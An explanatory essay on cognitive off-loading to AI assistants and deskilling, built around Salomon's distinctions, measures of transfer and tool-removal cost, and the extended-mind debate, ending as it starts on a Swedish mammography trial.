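# Off-loading thinking to AI assistants: Salomon's distinction and the evidence on deskilling

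## What off-loading and deskilling mean, and how they are measured

Cognitive off-loading is the use of an external aid to reduce the mental work that a task demands. People have long off-loaded arithmetic to calculators and route-finding to satellite navigation, and they now off-load whole stretches of reasoning to AI assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude. Someone working out 7/8 − 1/2 with an assistant can ask for the answer and copy down 3/8, or she can ask how to find a common denominator, then turn 1/2 into 4/8 and do the subtraction herself. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people a longer problem that includes this subtraction and let them ask an assistant for hints or answers.

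She writes 3/8 whether she asks the assistant about denominators or just asks for the answer. Any difference shows on the next problem, 5/6 − 1/4, which she does without the assistant. If she asked about denominators, she has a procedure to try: 12 is a multiple of both 6 and 4, so 10/12 − 3/12 = 7/12. If she asked for the answer, she may not know how to start, or she may have known the method since school and wanted to save half a minute. Her first answer sheet doesn't show which is true, and most of the difficulty in measuring how off-loading affects people starts with this problem.

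Off-loading is part of a wider idea called distributed cognition, the view that people often think together with other people and with tools, so a single brain is too small a unit to study. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins developed this idea in the 1990s, partly by watching the crew of a US navy ship work out its position, with some sailors taking bearings and others plotting them on a chart. The educational psychologist Gavriel Salomon is usually credited with dividing distributed cognition into two classes, shared cognition and off-loading. Shared cognition is thinking that people do jointly, typically in conversation, where each person's thinking changes in response to the other's. Off-loading is giving part of the work to an object, such as a calculator that does the arithmetic or a grocery list that holds what the shopper would otherwise have to remember.

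Asking for the answer to 7/8 − 1/2 is plain off-loading. Asking about the common denominator is harder to classify because it looks like a conversation and the person's next step depends on the reply, but she has still off-loaded recalling the method. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, imagine a student who could have the AI submit an answer for her, ask for a solution to review, ask for a solution with an explanation, or ask only for a suggestion about how to begin. They expect each to affect her differently. So knowing that a person off-loads doesn't tell us whether it harms her; we also need to know which part of the work she off-loads.

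### Skill loss and its lookalikes

Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports a survey of US health-care workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing their skills through over-reliance on AI. The article's subheading groups physicians with software engineers as people whose abilities AI degrades. AI may degrade the abilities of both groups, but a programmer meeting an unfamiliar code library has no old skill in that library to lose, unlike a physician who has read scans for twenty years.

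Cash and colleagues define a skill as a learned behaviour that a person carries out to do a task well, such as doing arithmetic or flying an aeroplane. They distinguish skills from basic cognitive abilities like working memory and selective attention, which they think may be more resistant to erosion. Deskilling is the loss of a skill one already had because one no longer practises it. *AI as Teammate* (2026) points out that in medical training this should be the easiest kind of harm to detect, because earlier assessments can show that the person was once competent. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) add in *Brainrot* that we should expect a skill to erode partially and over time, rather than all at once.

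*Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) draws on a meta-analysis of 53 studies in which skill loss grew from almost nothing just after training to about 1.4 standard deviations after a year without use. These figures may overstate the loss from off-loading, because someone who uses an assistant still sees the problems and perhaps reads the solutions. The paper also distinguishes how easily a skill can be retrieved from how firmly it is stored in memory. A skill that has become hard to retrieve can return once the tool is gone, provided it has not decayed too far. A test given right after the assistant is removed could therefore make the loss look more permanent than it is.

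A child who has got every fraction answer from an assistant has a different problem, because she never had the skill. Never-skilling means failing to acquire a skill because an aid did the work from the start. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* includes the mechanism in its definition, saying that AI displaces the cognitive work through which the capability would otherwise form. The child's scores never fall, so the gap shows only when she is compared with children who learned some other way. *AI In Dental Education* places never-skilling in the training years and deskilling among experienced clinicians. That is a fair rule of thumb, but a clinician with long general experience is more or less a trainee when she meets a kind of case for which she has hardly any mental pattern. Both works also list mis-skilling, which is learning flawed reasoning from wrong output. For example, a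 child might pick up the rule "subtract the tops, then subtract the bottoms" from a wrong answer about fractions.

Over-reliance means accepting an aid's output when one should have checked or rejected it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat it as a behaviour, something a person does on a particular occasion, and separate it from overdependence, which is a lasting pattern of putting the machine's judgment in place of one's own. Their example is a programmer who accepts code with a security hole despite having the expertise to act differently. The programmer's skill is intact; she just didn't use it. (Chalkidis and Søgaard use "over-reliance" more broadly, for excessive delegation at the expense of one's own capabilities, which makes it harder to keep the act apart from its long-run consequences.)

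Measures of over-reliance can miss lost skill. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as switching from a correct first decision to follow wrong AI advice. Someone who has lost the skill and swaps her own wrong answer for the assistant's wrong answer is therefore not counted. A low score could mean that users are alert to bad advice, or that few of them knew the right answer to begin with. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) makes a similar distinction between reviewers who defer to the tool and reviewers whose competence has decayed. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical might help if they are deferring to the tool, but those who have lost competence need practice.

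Finally, a temporary drop in effort after help disappears can look like deskilling. Liu and colleagues gave participants a "skip" button and told them that wrong answers carried no penalty, so that skipping would show how willing people were to keep trying. They suggest that an assistant which finishes a task in seconds changes a person's sense of how long the task should take, and that unaided work then feels like more of a chore. If so, someone might do worse straight after losing the assistant even though she knows fractions as well as before. They regard skipping as a measure of motivation independent of ability, which seems too strong to me, because a person who has forgotten how to divide fractions has a good reason to skip. They also scored skips as wrong answers, so the solve rate reflects both skill and willingness to try. They tested people immediately, and it is unknown whether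 any such drop lasts until the next day.

### Two measures

Effects *with* a tool are what a person achieves while using it. Effects *of* a tool are what remains from that use when she works without it, and a lasting gain of this kind is called a cognitive residue. Evidence for effects of a tool must come from how well people do on new problems without the assistant. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, turns the distinction into two quantities. The paper was written for researchers who study how people check whether online claims are true, but its definitions work equally well for fractions.

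The transfer effect compares two ways of having practised. Write *c* for the practice condition of interest, say practice with an assistant, and *k* for the alternative, which Trattner calls the comparator. *Y* is 1 when a person gets an item right and 0 when she gets it wrong, and E stands for the average over people and items:

Transfer effect of *c* against *k* = E[*Y* later, unaided, after *c*] − E[*Y* later, unaided, after *k*]

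The later test has to use new items, or it would only measure memory for old answers. It also has to come after a delay, such as the 7 to 14 days Trattner suggests. Everything else stays the same for the two measurements being subtracted, including the population, the difficulty of the items and the other resources people may use.

The tool-removal cost holds past practice fixed and varies whether the tool is there now:

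Tool-removal cost after *c* = E[*Y* now, with the tool] − E[*Y* now, without it]

The name is misleading, as Trattner acknowledges, because the quantity measures how much the tool helps at the moment, not whether a skill has been lost. Someone who multiplies four-digit numbers more accurately with a calculator than without one has a positive tool-removal cost on the day she buys it, before she has had time to forget anything. Trattner also wants researchers to report both averages alongside the difference, because a 20-point difference could mean 90% with the tool and 70% without it, or 75% and 55%.

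Trattner's own hypothetical example shows how much depends on the comparator. Suppose that, on the later unaided test, people score 70% after practising with AI, 70% after active practice without it, and 60% after no additional practice. Suppose also that the tool-removal cost after AI practice is 20 points. Then:

- against active practice, the transfer effect is 70 − 70 = 0 points;
- against no additional practice, it is 70 − 60 = +10 points.

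A school deciding whether to replace ordinary exercises with the assistant would use the first line and conclude that the tool is harmless, while a charity offering it to people who would otherwise do no exercises would use the second and conclude that it is helpful. Both would be right, because they compare the same 70% with different baselines. If the figure after AI practice were 65% instead, the tool would look harmful to the school (−5) and still helpful to the charity (+5). None of these subtractions uses the 20-point drop when the tool is removed.

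A study that fails to find a difference between two kinds of practice has not shown that they are equally good. Trattner asks researchers to decide in advance the largest difference they would regard as negligible, and to claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval falls within that margin in either direction. With a margin of five points, an interval from −3 to +4 would support a claim of equivalence, but one from −12 to +12 would be inconclusive.

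These numbers also don't show whether anyone lost a skill. If all three groups had started at 60%, the people who practised, with or without AI, gained 10 points, but if all three had started at 75%, every group got worse. A negative transfer effect relative to active practice doesn't show a loss of skill either, because people can learn less than the comparison group and still learn something. To show deskilling, a study would need an unaided test before the tool arrived and another of matched difficulty after a long period of use. It should also have a group that kept working without the tool, and some check on effort. The best-known clinical evidence, on colonoscopy, is a before-and-after comparison, and Gan and Gan note that it cannot by itself separate lost skill from changes in effort or in the mix of patients.

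Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose a related measure for people who repeatedly make the same kind of decision, such as doctors making diagnoses. Their "skilling effect" compares the outcome when a decision-maker loses assistance she has had until then with the outcome if she had never had it. Among trained professionals, the never-assisted group has kept practising, so a negative value comes fairly close to what most people mean by deskilling. But the effect is measured just as assistance is withdrawn, when any drop in effort would be recent, so it would be useful to add a delayed test like Trattner's. Most trials have not looked for effects of this kind. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, 51 examined how users' behaviour changes over repeated exposure.

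### Catching the tool's mistakes

Losing the ability to subtract fractions might not matter much if the assistant were always right. Suppose it subtracts the tops and the bottoms separately and answers 7/8 − 1/2 with 6/6. A person who has forgotten about common denominators can still reject this if she remembers that 7/8 is less than one and that subtracting from it can't make it equal one. If the assistant answers 5/8, that rough sense of size is less likely to help her notice the mistake, and she probably has to do the sum. The skill of catching an error therefore overlaps with the skill of solving the problem, and how much they overlap depends on the error. For this reason, Gan and Gan define the skill of catching an error, which they call verification capacity, relative to a specified error.

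An ordinary unaided test therefore gives only indirect evidence about whether people catch an assistant's errors. Trattner points out that researchers cannot learn how people handle a fallible assistant by studying one that gives only correct advice. They have to include some wrong answers and record how people respond. In the fraction experiments of Liu and colleagues, the assistant had the correct solution to every problem in advance, so the results are evidence about what people can do alone, but not about whether they catch errors.

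The central question is whether off-loading removes the skill a person needs to catch the tool's errors. On Salomon's view, what a person retains depends on how she worked with the tool, so asking for the method should have a different lasting effect from asking for the answer. Defenders of the "extended mind", an idea from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, hold that a reliable tool can form part of a person's cognitive system, which suggests judging the person and the tool together. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation removes the ordinary work that keeps its human supervisor able to cope when something goes wrong.

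## Salomon's view: what stays with a person depends on how they worked with the tool

The sentence that credits Salomon with two classes of distributed cognition comes from Wikipedia's article *Distributed cognition*, as do the calculator and grocery list examples. An early copy of the article dates his statement to 1993, later versions date it to 1997, and a website that reuses the text dates it to 1999.

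The article cites *Distributed Cognitions*, a collection of essays that Salomon edited and Cambridge University Press first published in 1993. A library catalogue lists a 1997 edition of Salomon's *Distributed cognitions* (1997), which probably explains the later date. Pea (1993) also discusses off-loading reasoning onto artifacts in another chapter of the collection, *Practices of distributed intelligence and designs for education*. The encyclopedia gives no page number, and it is much harder to establish that Salomon drew the line between people and objects than to explain the date.

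New Learning Online's *Salomon on Distributed Cognition* reprints passages from Salomon's own chapter, "No distribution without individuals' cognition". In them, he describes thinking that an individual carries out jointly with "peers, teachers, or culturally provided tools", and he puts all three in one system. His example is a physician who reaches a diagnosis while working with colleagues or with an intelligent expert system (a program that applies specialists' knowledge to a case). Either way, he writes, the diagnosis is a joint product that can't be credited to one partner alone. The passages don't mention a calculator or a grocery list, and they don't divide people from objects but, if anything, group them together.

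He also counts the ability to off-load among the goals of education, because students will have to handle new situations in a quickly changing world. He wants them to be able to off-load intellectual tasks "onto the technological and social environment", so his use of the term includes off-loading onto other people. For example, a manager who hands a contract to a lawyer and signs whatever comes back has off-loaded the reading of it.

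The encyclopedia could still be right. In the same chapter, Salomon promises to show that cases of distributed cognition are not all of the same nature, and he may have had the two classes in mind. But the attribution is unconfirmed, both for the distinction between people and objects and for the two examples. The wording may blend several people's work. EduTechWiki's *Distributed cognition* quotes a passage by Lehtinen and colleagues that credits Norman and Perkins with the idea of thinking spread between humans and machines, and cites Salomon for a system that includes peers, teachers and tools together. The shopping list is a stock example in the field. Hutchins mentions one in *Cognitive Artifacts*, along with a calendar and a string tied around the finger.

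The attribution affects what we should expect from AI assistants. If the distinction is between people and objects, an assistant is an object and every use of it is off-loading, even a long exchange about common denominators. If a diagnosis made with an expert system is as joint as one made with colleagues, a person can work with a machine as a partner or merely hand work to it, as she can with a colleague. Salomon's other writings from these years fit this second view much better.

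### Effects with a tool and effects of it

Salomon certainly did write about what stays with a person after using a tool. In *Partners in Cognition*, Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991) distinguished effects *with* a technology from effects *of* it. Perkins (1993) took up the same distinction in his chapter of the book and described effects *with* a technology as amplifications of the user's cognitive powers.

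*Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* (Salomon, 1998), a paper based on a 1997 lecture, explains the difference with a metronome. A pianist who plays along with the ticking keeps better time, which is an effect *with* the metronome. She may also develop a better general sense of rhythm, which is an effect *of* it. Because Salomon requires the improvement to be general, the pianist would have to keep time in a piece she has never played to the ticking, not just in the practice piece with the metronome off. Similarly, the person who asked about common denominators has to manage 5/6 − 1/4.

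Salomon's cognitive residue covers more than doing the same task alone. His 1998 examples include getting better at working in a team, finding information, formulating an intelligent question and changing the focus of a search that is going nowhere. Someone might spend a year with an assistant and learn to ask much better questions but subtract fractions no better than before, and a fractions test would miss the improvement. It's a little unclear whether this improvement should count as an effect *of* the assistant, because the 1991 definition refers to people working away from machines, and she would mostly use the skill when she has an assistant. But she could also use it to question a human expert, so researchers could test for it that way.

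In their 1991 article, Salomon and colleagues also ask whether intelligence belongs to the individual or to the person and machine together. They offer two views and don't reduce one to the other. One focuses mainly on the improved performance of the partnership, and the other mainly on the residue that stays with the person, which they describe as educationally valued. A hospital that wants correct diagnoses now has good reason to focus on the partnership, while a medical school has good reason to focus on the residue, since its students will work with different software in ten years and occasionally with none.

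Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *When AI performs, what remains?*, draw a similar distinction for today's assistants. They would assess an individual by her unassisted performance, by what she retains and transfers to new tasks, and by whether she can spot an error without a prompt from the AI. They would assess the human–AI system separately, by its joint output, its reliability and the quality of human oversight. This lets researchers see when a system performs better while the people in it become less able to supervise or replace it. Salomon's distinction has the same use, although he was interested in learners rather than supervisors.

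Researchers still fail to separate effects with a tool from effects of it. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) argues that work on AI in education rarely examines the difference, and cites as an example a meta-analysis of 69 studies intended to measure the impact of ChatGPT and similar tools on "student learning". It also describes a study in which undergraduates gave better feedback on one another's work with AI assistance, but the improvement shrank when the assistance was removed. In Salomon's terms, there was an effect with the tool and, at most, a small effect of it.

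### Mindful engagement

Salomon and colleagues argue that both kinds of effect depend on the person's "mindful engagement" in the partnership. Salomon and Globerson (1989), in *When teams do not function the way they ought to*, equate mindful activity with learning that is active, generative and effortful. "Generative" means roughly that the learner produces something herself, such as a guess, a step or an explanation, instead of only taking in someone else's work. On this definition, reading a worked solution carefully is a borderline case, and copying down the answer 3/8 is not mindful.

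Salomon (1990), in *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology*, adds that the quality of a person's work with a computer program also depends on the setting and on her goals. This makes it harder to know what "using AI" does to people. A student preparing for an exam and a clerk rushing to finish a form might type the same question about 7/8 − 1/2 and get the same reply. The student has a reason to work out where the 4/8 came from, but the clerk has no such reason and isn't careless for skipping it.

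The claim that even effects *with* a tool depend on engagement is harder to accept for present-day assistants. In 1991, a person who put no thought into using a word processor or a modelling program got an empty page or a bad model. Someone can now paste a problem into an assistant and get a correct solution without having read the problem. The claim may be only one of degree. According to a database summary of *Partners in Cognition*, computers, like older technologies such as writing, reach their full potential for enriching performance when the user is consciously engaged. This is compatible with performance improving a good deal without engagement, at least on tasks that the assistant can do by itself. The residue that stays with the person still depends on engagement, because the assistant can't do the learning for them.

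A theory based on engagement may also become impossible to refute. If someone uses an assistant for a month and learns nothing, a defender of Salomon can say that she wasn't engaged, and if she learns a lot, that she must have been. To avoid this, researchers have to decide who counts as engaged before they see the test results. They could record whether each person attempted a step before asking for help. Better still, they could randomly assign people to a version of the assistant that requires an attempt or to one that doesn't. Without random assignment, a residue among the engaged users might only show that people who already knew more, or cared more, chose to engage.

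### How a residue could form

Learning requires engagement. To explain how learning happens, Salomon's 1990 article discusses two mechanisms, which he calls skill stretching and skill internalisation.

A tool stretches a skill when working with it makes mental demands that the person had not faced before. Suppose an assistant requires a student to type in whether 7/8 − 1/2 will be more or less than a half before it helps her with the sum. She might never have bothered to estimate on paper. Now she has to notice that 7/8 is less than one, so taking away a half must leave less than a half. If she does this often enough, she may get better at estimating, and she would keep that ability when the assistant is gone.

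Salomon takes the idea of internalisation from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. Salomon and Almog (1998), in *Educational Psychology and Technology*, summarise Vygotsky's theory as the claim that people develop largely by turning exchanges with others into tools for their own thinking. A teacher who asks "what number do both of these go into?" every time a child meets two fractions is at first doing part of the child's thinking. Later the child asks herself the question. Salomon thought a computer program could play the teacher's part. The 1990 article cites a study by Salomon, Globerson and Guterman whose title describes readers "internalizing" ways of monitoring their own reading from a program called the Reading Partner.

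In both mechanisms the person ends up doing the mental operation herself, whether because the tool demanded it or because she took it over. Someone who asks for the answer and copies it has had no new demand placed on her and has met no question worth taking over. Salomon and Almog add a reason why quick answers might teach so little. They describe learning as something that starts when a learner senses a conflict, a contradiction or an unsolved problem, and is puzzled or annoyed by it. An assistant that answers within two seconds cuts that state short. (The application to assistants is an inference; Salomon and Almog were writing about the classrooms of the 1990s.)

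Internalisation could also leave people with bad habits. In his 1998 paper, Salomon worried about hypermedia, the linked pages and pictures that students were then starting to explore. He argued that its links rest on casual association rather than on cause and effect or rule and example, and that students who spend their time following them might come to organise their own knowledge in the same flimsy way. He called this the "Butterfly Defect". He acknowledged that there was too little research for a clear answer, but thought the little there was supported the general idea that a program's structure can shape how its users organise knowledge. So a theory that predicts lasting effects *of* a tool from how people work with it has to allow for harmful ones.

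Salomon expected the effects to be much stronger for students who built hypermedia programs than for those who only browsed them. Both groups used the same technology, but he thought what they did with it made the difference. Salomon and Almog similarly ask why the same practice sheet should improve anyone's mathematics just because a computer delivers it instead of a booklet.

### Individuals and partnerships change each other

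By 1993 Salomon thought that enthusiasts for distributed cognition had overcorrected for psychology's obsession with the single mind by leaving the individual out of the theory. His chapter argues that thinking can spread across a partnership only if there are "sources" for it to spread from, and that each source can grow, so that the partners are more intelligent the next time they work together.

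The result is a cycle that Salomon and Almog describe as a reciprocal spiral. For example, two students might work out together that fractions need a common denominator. One of them then discovers on her own that the smallest common denominator keeps the numbers manageable. She shares this with the group, which can now do harder problems, and she learns something else from those. Salomon's 1998 paper describes in general terms how a child takes in what the group has built, her own knowledge changes, and she uses it to change what the group does. A researcher who measures only the group's work, or only each child's solo test, will therefore miss part of this process.

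Salomon describes a spiral of growth, but the same spiral could run downwards. A person who contributes less to each exchange learns less from it and has less to contribute to the next. Between two students, the decline would soon show in their joint work. With an AI assistant it might go unnoticed, because developers improve the assistant whether or not its users learn anything. The joint results could then improve every year while the person's share of the work shrinks. Riva and colleagues want their separate measures to reveal this.

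In the 1998 paper Salomon quotes the psychologist William Damon, who observed that individuals sometimes need "to resist the collective illusions created by a group". Damon meant groups of learners, but the remark also fits a person whose assistant has told her, in fluent prose, that 7/8 − 1/2 is 5/8, which is wrong. She can resist only if she has some understanding of her own. Salomon doesn't develop this into a theory of catching errors, but it suggests why he would care about the residue even if the tool were always available.

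### Talk without shared thinking

If engagement is what counts, conversation with other people should sometimes fail to produce shared thinking. Salomon and Globerson argued this in 1989, when many educators hoped that teamwork would make students more mindful. They write that it sometimes does, but that teams are social systems, and they describe four effects that keep teams from working well.

The best known of the team effects that Salomon and Globerson describe is the free-rider effect, in which some members let others do the work. It can lead to the "sucker" effect, in which a capable member notices that she is doing the others' work and cuts her own effort to avoid being exploited. They also name a status-differential effect, where members with higher standing dominate, and a "ganging up" effect, where members join forces to get the task over with. They conclude that psychologists can't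 understand a team by studying each member's thinking, or simple exchanges between members, because thought, motivation and behaviour in a team come to depend on one another.

A free rider who sits through an hour of lively discussion hasn't shared in the thinking, because her own thinking hasn't changed in response to anyone else's. She has in effect off-loaded the task onto her classmates, even if a teacher who counts minutes of talk would record her as taking part. This is the clearest reason in Salomon's work for not basing the distinction between shared and off-loaded thinking on whether the partner is a person or an object. Talking with people doesn't guarantee shared cognition, so chatting with an AI system doesn't either, though whether such an exchange can ever meet his conditions is a separate question.

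Free riding on an assistant may in one respect be easier than free riding on a classmate. In the sucker effect, a classmate who feels exploited stops helping. This is bad for the team, but it also limits free riding, because the free rider then has to do something. An ordinary assistant keeps producing answers however little the user contributes. This is an extrapolation from Salomon and Globerson's account, and the effects of status, which they also discuss, might outweigh it, since a student who stays quiet in a group because others have higher status may be quite willing to ask a machine a naive question.

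### Four predictions

Salomon wrote about the software and classrooms of the 1980s and 1990s and made no forecasts about today's assistants, so the following predictions are inferences from his work.

1. Off-loading a task to an assistant raises a person's performance while she has it and leaves little residue.
2. Working with an assistant as an engaged partner leaves a residue.
3. The manner in which someone works with a partner matters more for the residue than whether the partner is a person or a machine.
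4. Someone who off-loads gets worse at catching errors only where catching them draws on the skill she no longer practises.

Neither of the two mechanisms operates on a person who only collects answers, so by Salomon's account she should show a clear tool-removal cost, in Trattner's terms. On a later test without the assistant, she should do worse than people who practised unaided and hardly better than people who did not practise at all. If people who merely copied answers did as well on that test as people who had worked the problems themselves, the result would count against Salomon. The prediction is not an argument against off-loading in general. Salomon wanted schools to teach it, and it does no harm when the person has no wish to remember the material, as with a shopping list after the shopping is done.

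If Salomon is right, people who work with an AI assistant as engaged partners should later do better without it than people who had no practice, though not necessarily better than people who did good exercises without AI. Skill stretching gives some reason to hope that working with an assistant might beat the exercises too, because it can place demands on a person that a page of exercises doesn't.

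The claim about persons and machines is the most distinctive of the four, because the encyclopedia's version of Salomon implies something close to the opposite. To test it, researchers could assign people at random to a human tutor or an AI assistant, and also to working through the steps or receiving the answers. Suppose that a week later the four groups got these scores on new problems, with no help:

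| | Human tutor | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Worked through the steps | 72% | 70% |
| Received the answers | 56% | 55% |

How people worked makes a difference of 15 or 16 points here, while whether they worked with a tutor or an assistant makes a difference of only one or two, as we would expect from Salomon's view. If the tutor's groups had instead scored 72% and 66% and the assistant's groups 58% and 52%, the kind of partner would account for 14 points and the way of working for only six, and the prediction would have failed. It is easier to compare engaged and passive users of the same assistant, but that tests only half of the claim because it leaves out human partners.

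The prediction about catching errors has the weakest support in Salomon's texts. He wrote much more about what learners gain from a tool than about what competent people lose, so the prediction also has to assume that skills fade when people stop using them. The research on skill loss described earlier makes that plausible. The "only" in the prediction comes from his view of ability. Salomon and Almog reject the idea that skills are general-purpose and carry over from one field to another. They think rich knowledge of a particular field is usually more useful than a well-trained general skill, and that transfer between settings has to be cultivated. If so, a person who stops subtracting fractions should lose the abilities that subtracting fractions maintained, and a course in critical thinking would be a poor substitute for that practice.

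Suppose she has handed all such sums to an assistant for five years but still halves recipes and reads measuring jugs. She should still reject 6/6 as an answer to 7/8 − 1/2, because she has regularly used her sense of the size of fractions, but she will probably accept 5/8, the other wrong answer discussed earlier. A researcher could test whether the loss is this selective by planting both errors. If she accepts 6/6 as well, lost skill in subtraction can't be the whole explanation. She may have stopped checking, and Salomon's account of what a partnership leaves behind explains much less about that.

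## The view that person and tool should be judged together

Several writers on distributed cognition hold that we should usually assess a person together with the tools she normally has. We normally judge an accountant with her spreadsheet and a carpenter with his tape measure. Someone who forgets how to subtract fractions after five years with an AI assistant is worse off if we judge her without it, but on these writers' view, much of what looks like lost skill is a sensible shift of work from the person to the tool.

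### Intelligence built into tools

In his 1993 chapter, Pea describes a forest ranger who measures tree trunks to estimate how much timber a plot of land holds. With an ordinary tape, she measures a trunk as 6 feet around. She has to remember that the circumference divided by the diameter is about 22/7, set up 6/*d* = 22/7, cross-multiply to get 22*d* = 42, and divide to get a diameter of about 1.9 feet. She could go wrong at any step. Then someone invents a tape with the conversion built into its scale. She wraps it around the trunk and reads off the diameter, 1.9 feet.

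Pea thinks such a tape carries the reasoning of its designers. The ranger can now go wrong only by misreading the number or by using the tape for a job it doesn't suit, such as measuring a plank. She can forget the formula and still measure trees better than before. She cares about timber, and the formula was only a means of estimating it.

In *Cognition, Distributed*, Hutchins gives a similar example from navigation. If a ship covers 1,500 yards in three minutes, an experienced navigator sees at once that its speed is 15 knots, because the speed in knots equals the number of hundreds of yards covered in three minutes. (Three minutes is a twentieth of an hour, and a nautical mile is roughly 2,000 yards.) The rule only works for three-minute intervals, so if the ship covers 4,000 yards in seven minutes, the navigator lays a straight edge across a nomogram, a chart with one scale each for distance,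 time and speed. The edge touches 4,000 on the distance scale and 7 on the time scale, and it crosses the speed scale at about 17 knots.

The nomogram prevents the mistakes people make in algebra, but Hutchins objects to the idea that such tools amplify a person's abilities. The navigator is lining up an edge and reading a scale, which people are good at, rather than doing algebra better than before. A test of her algebra would measure a skill she doesn't need for this job.

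The same reasoning applies to groups. Blomberg, in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, summarises how the navy team that Hutchins studied fixed the ship's position. Two sailors each sighted a landmark through a telescopic device and reported its direction by telephone. A third wrote the bearings in a log, and a fourth drew the two lines of sight on a chart. The ship was where the lines crossed. Each sailor's job was trivial, but together the jobs amounted to computing the position. Testing each sailor alone would therefore reveal little about how well the team could navigate.

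If we are to judge whole systems, we need some way to tell good ones from bad ones. Perkins, in *Person-plus*, gives the name "person-plus" to a person together with her surroundings, and "person-solo" to the person alone. A student with a well-organised notebook on the year 1066 has, on his view, learned what is in the notebook as well as what is in her head. He proposes that it makes no difference in principle where the knowledge is, as long as she has equivalent access to it. He examines that access under four headings:

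- **Knowledge:** what the system holds, including strategies and standards of proof as well as facts.
- **Representation:** whether the knowledge is in a form the person can use, such as a drawing instead of a column of figures.
- **Retrieval:** whether she can find it when she needs it.
- **Construction:** whether she has somewhere to put the pieces together, such as scratch paper.

An engineer designing a bridge does well on all four because she has tables of material strengths, indexes, sketches and design software. A student in an exam hall lacks most of these aids. Perkins complains that schools keep trying to turn the person-plus into a person-solo, although hardly anyone works alone in this sense after leaving school.

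Pea makes this complaint against Salomon. Salomon and his colleagues had warned that a person who contributes little to a partnership with a computer may lose skill and interest, and had argued that the world still needs independent thinkers. Pea replies that schools already let students use pencils as memory aids, and that nobody proposes to make them do all their mathematics orally. He calls the "pure, solo intelligence" that Salomon's group wanted "a theoretician's fantasy". Where boredom or deskilling is a real danger, he would rotate the parts of a task between person and computer, or redesign the job to make it less routine.

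Pea admits a trade-off. Tools let many more people take part in complex work but may leave them with less understanding of its foundations. Insisting on unaided work may deepen understanding but exclude many people. He thinks research can show which arrangements serve which ends, but what education should aim for remains a moral question. That seems right, and it means a skill can be worth keeping for its own sake even when the person and tool together can do the work without it.

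### Otto's notebook

Pea reserves the word "cognition" for what people do. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, go further and argue that a tool can be part of someone's mind. They start from the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Turning a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while imagining the turn takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant did the turning, we would call it part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the player's head.

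Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument to beliefs. Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and also walks to 53rd Street. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Since the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, they say that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook.

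If Clark and Chalmers are right, a large drop in performance when a tool is removed is not in itself a cause for concern. Otto would be lost without his notebook, just as Inga would be without the relevant part of her brain, and nobody calls her over-reliant on her brain. One objection is that a notebook is easier to lose. Clark and Chalmers answer that brains also fail, for example when people are drunk or asleep, and that what matters is whether the resource is generally there when needed.

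They don't think that just any source of information counts. Otto's notebook has four features that make it a good case:

1. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically accepts what he finds there.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, which is why it is there.

Clark and Chalmers question whether past acceptance is necessary but regard the other three criteria as crucial. They expected the internet to fail several of them for most people.

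An AI assistant on a phone could easily meet the conditions of constant use and easy access. It mostly fails the condition of past acceptance, because it composes most of its answers on the spot and the user has never seen them before. Automatic acceptance is the main problem, because a user who meets this condition also accepts the assistant's mistakes. Checking its answers first would give her more protection, but the assistant would then be more like a source she consults than a part of her mind.

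Clark and Chalmers's character Twin Otto shows the danger, although they use him to make a different point. He is just like Otto except that he once wrote in his notebook, by mistake, that the museum is on 51st Street. They say that he believes this, and he walks to 51st Street. He doesn't notice the mistake because he keeps the address only in the notebook. This may be tolerable for a notebook that he wrote himself and that replaces a failing memory, but it is harder to accept for a healthy person whose assistant produces new answers all day.

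Clark recommends that users of generative AI take a different attitude from Otto's. *AI may blunt our thinking skills* (Frankel, 2025) quotes his advice to treat it like a colleague who "sometimes has great ideas, but sometimes is entirely off the rails". He thinks "hybrid cognition", as he calls it, goes better when people think about a subject before they turn to the AI. He allows some laziness when pulling together publicly available information, but would still double-check the result. He also worries that people are making themselves vulnerable to power cuts and cyberattacks, and accepts that off-loading can lead to more off-loading. His advice is close in practice to Salomon's mindful engagement, but his reason is partly different, since he wants the joint work to be good, while Salomon mostly wanted the person to keep something afterwards.

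Some philosophers reject the extended mind altogether. Blomberg cites Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, who accept that a ship's team computes its position but maintain that cognition in fact happens only in brains. We can mostly set this dispute aside when deciding whether deskilling matters. According to Blomberg, Robert Rupert points out that one can study a person together with her surroundings without holding that her mind extends into them. A hospital can judge its radiologists and their software by their joint results without deciding whether the software is part of the radiologists' minds.

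### What the mammography trial measured

A large Swedish trial shows why a hospital might want to judge radiologists and AI together. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of breast screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI system decided whether each mammogram needed one reader or two, and also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

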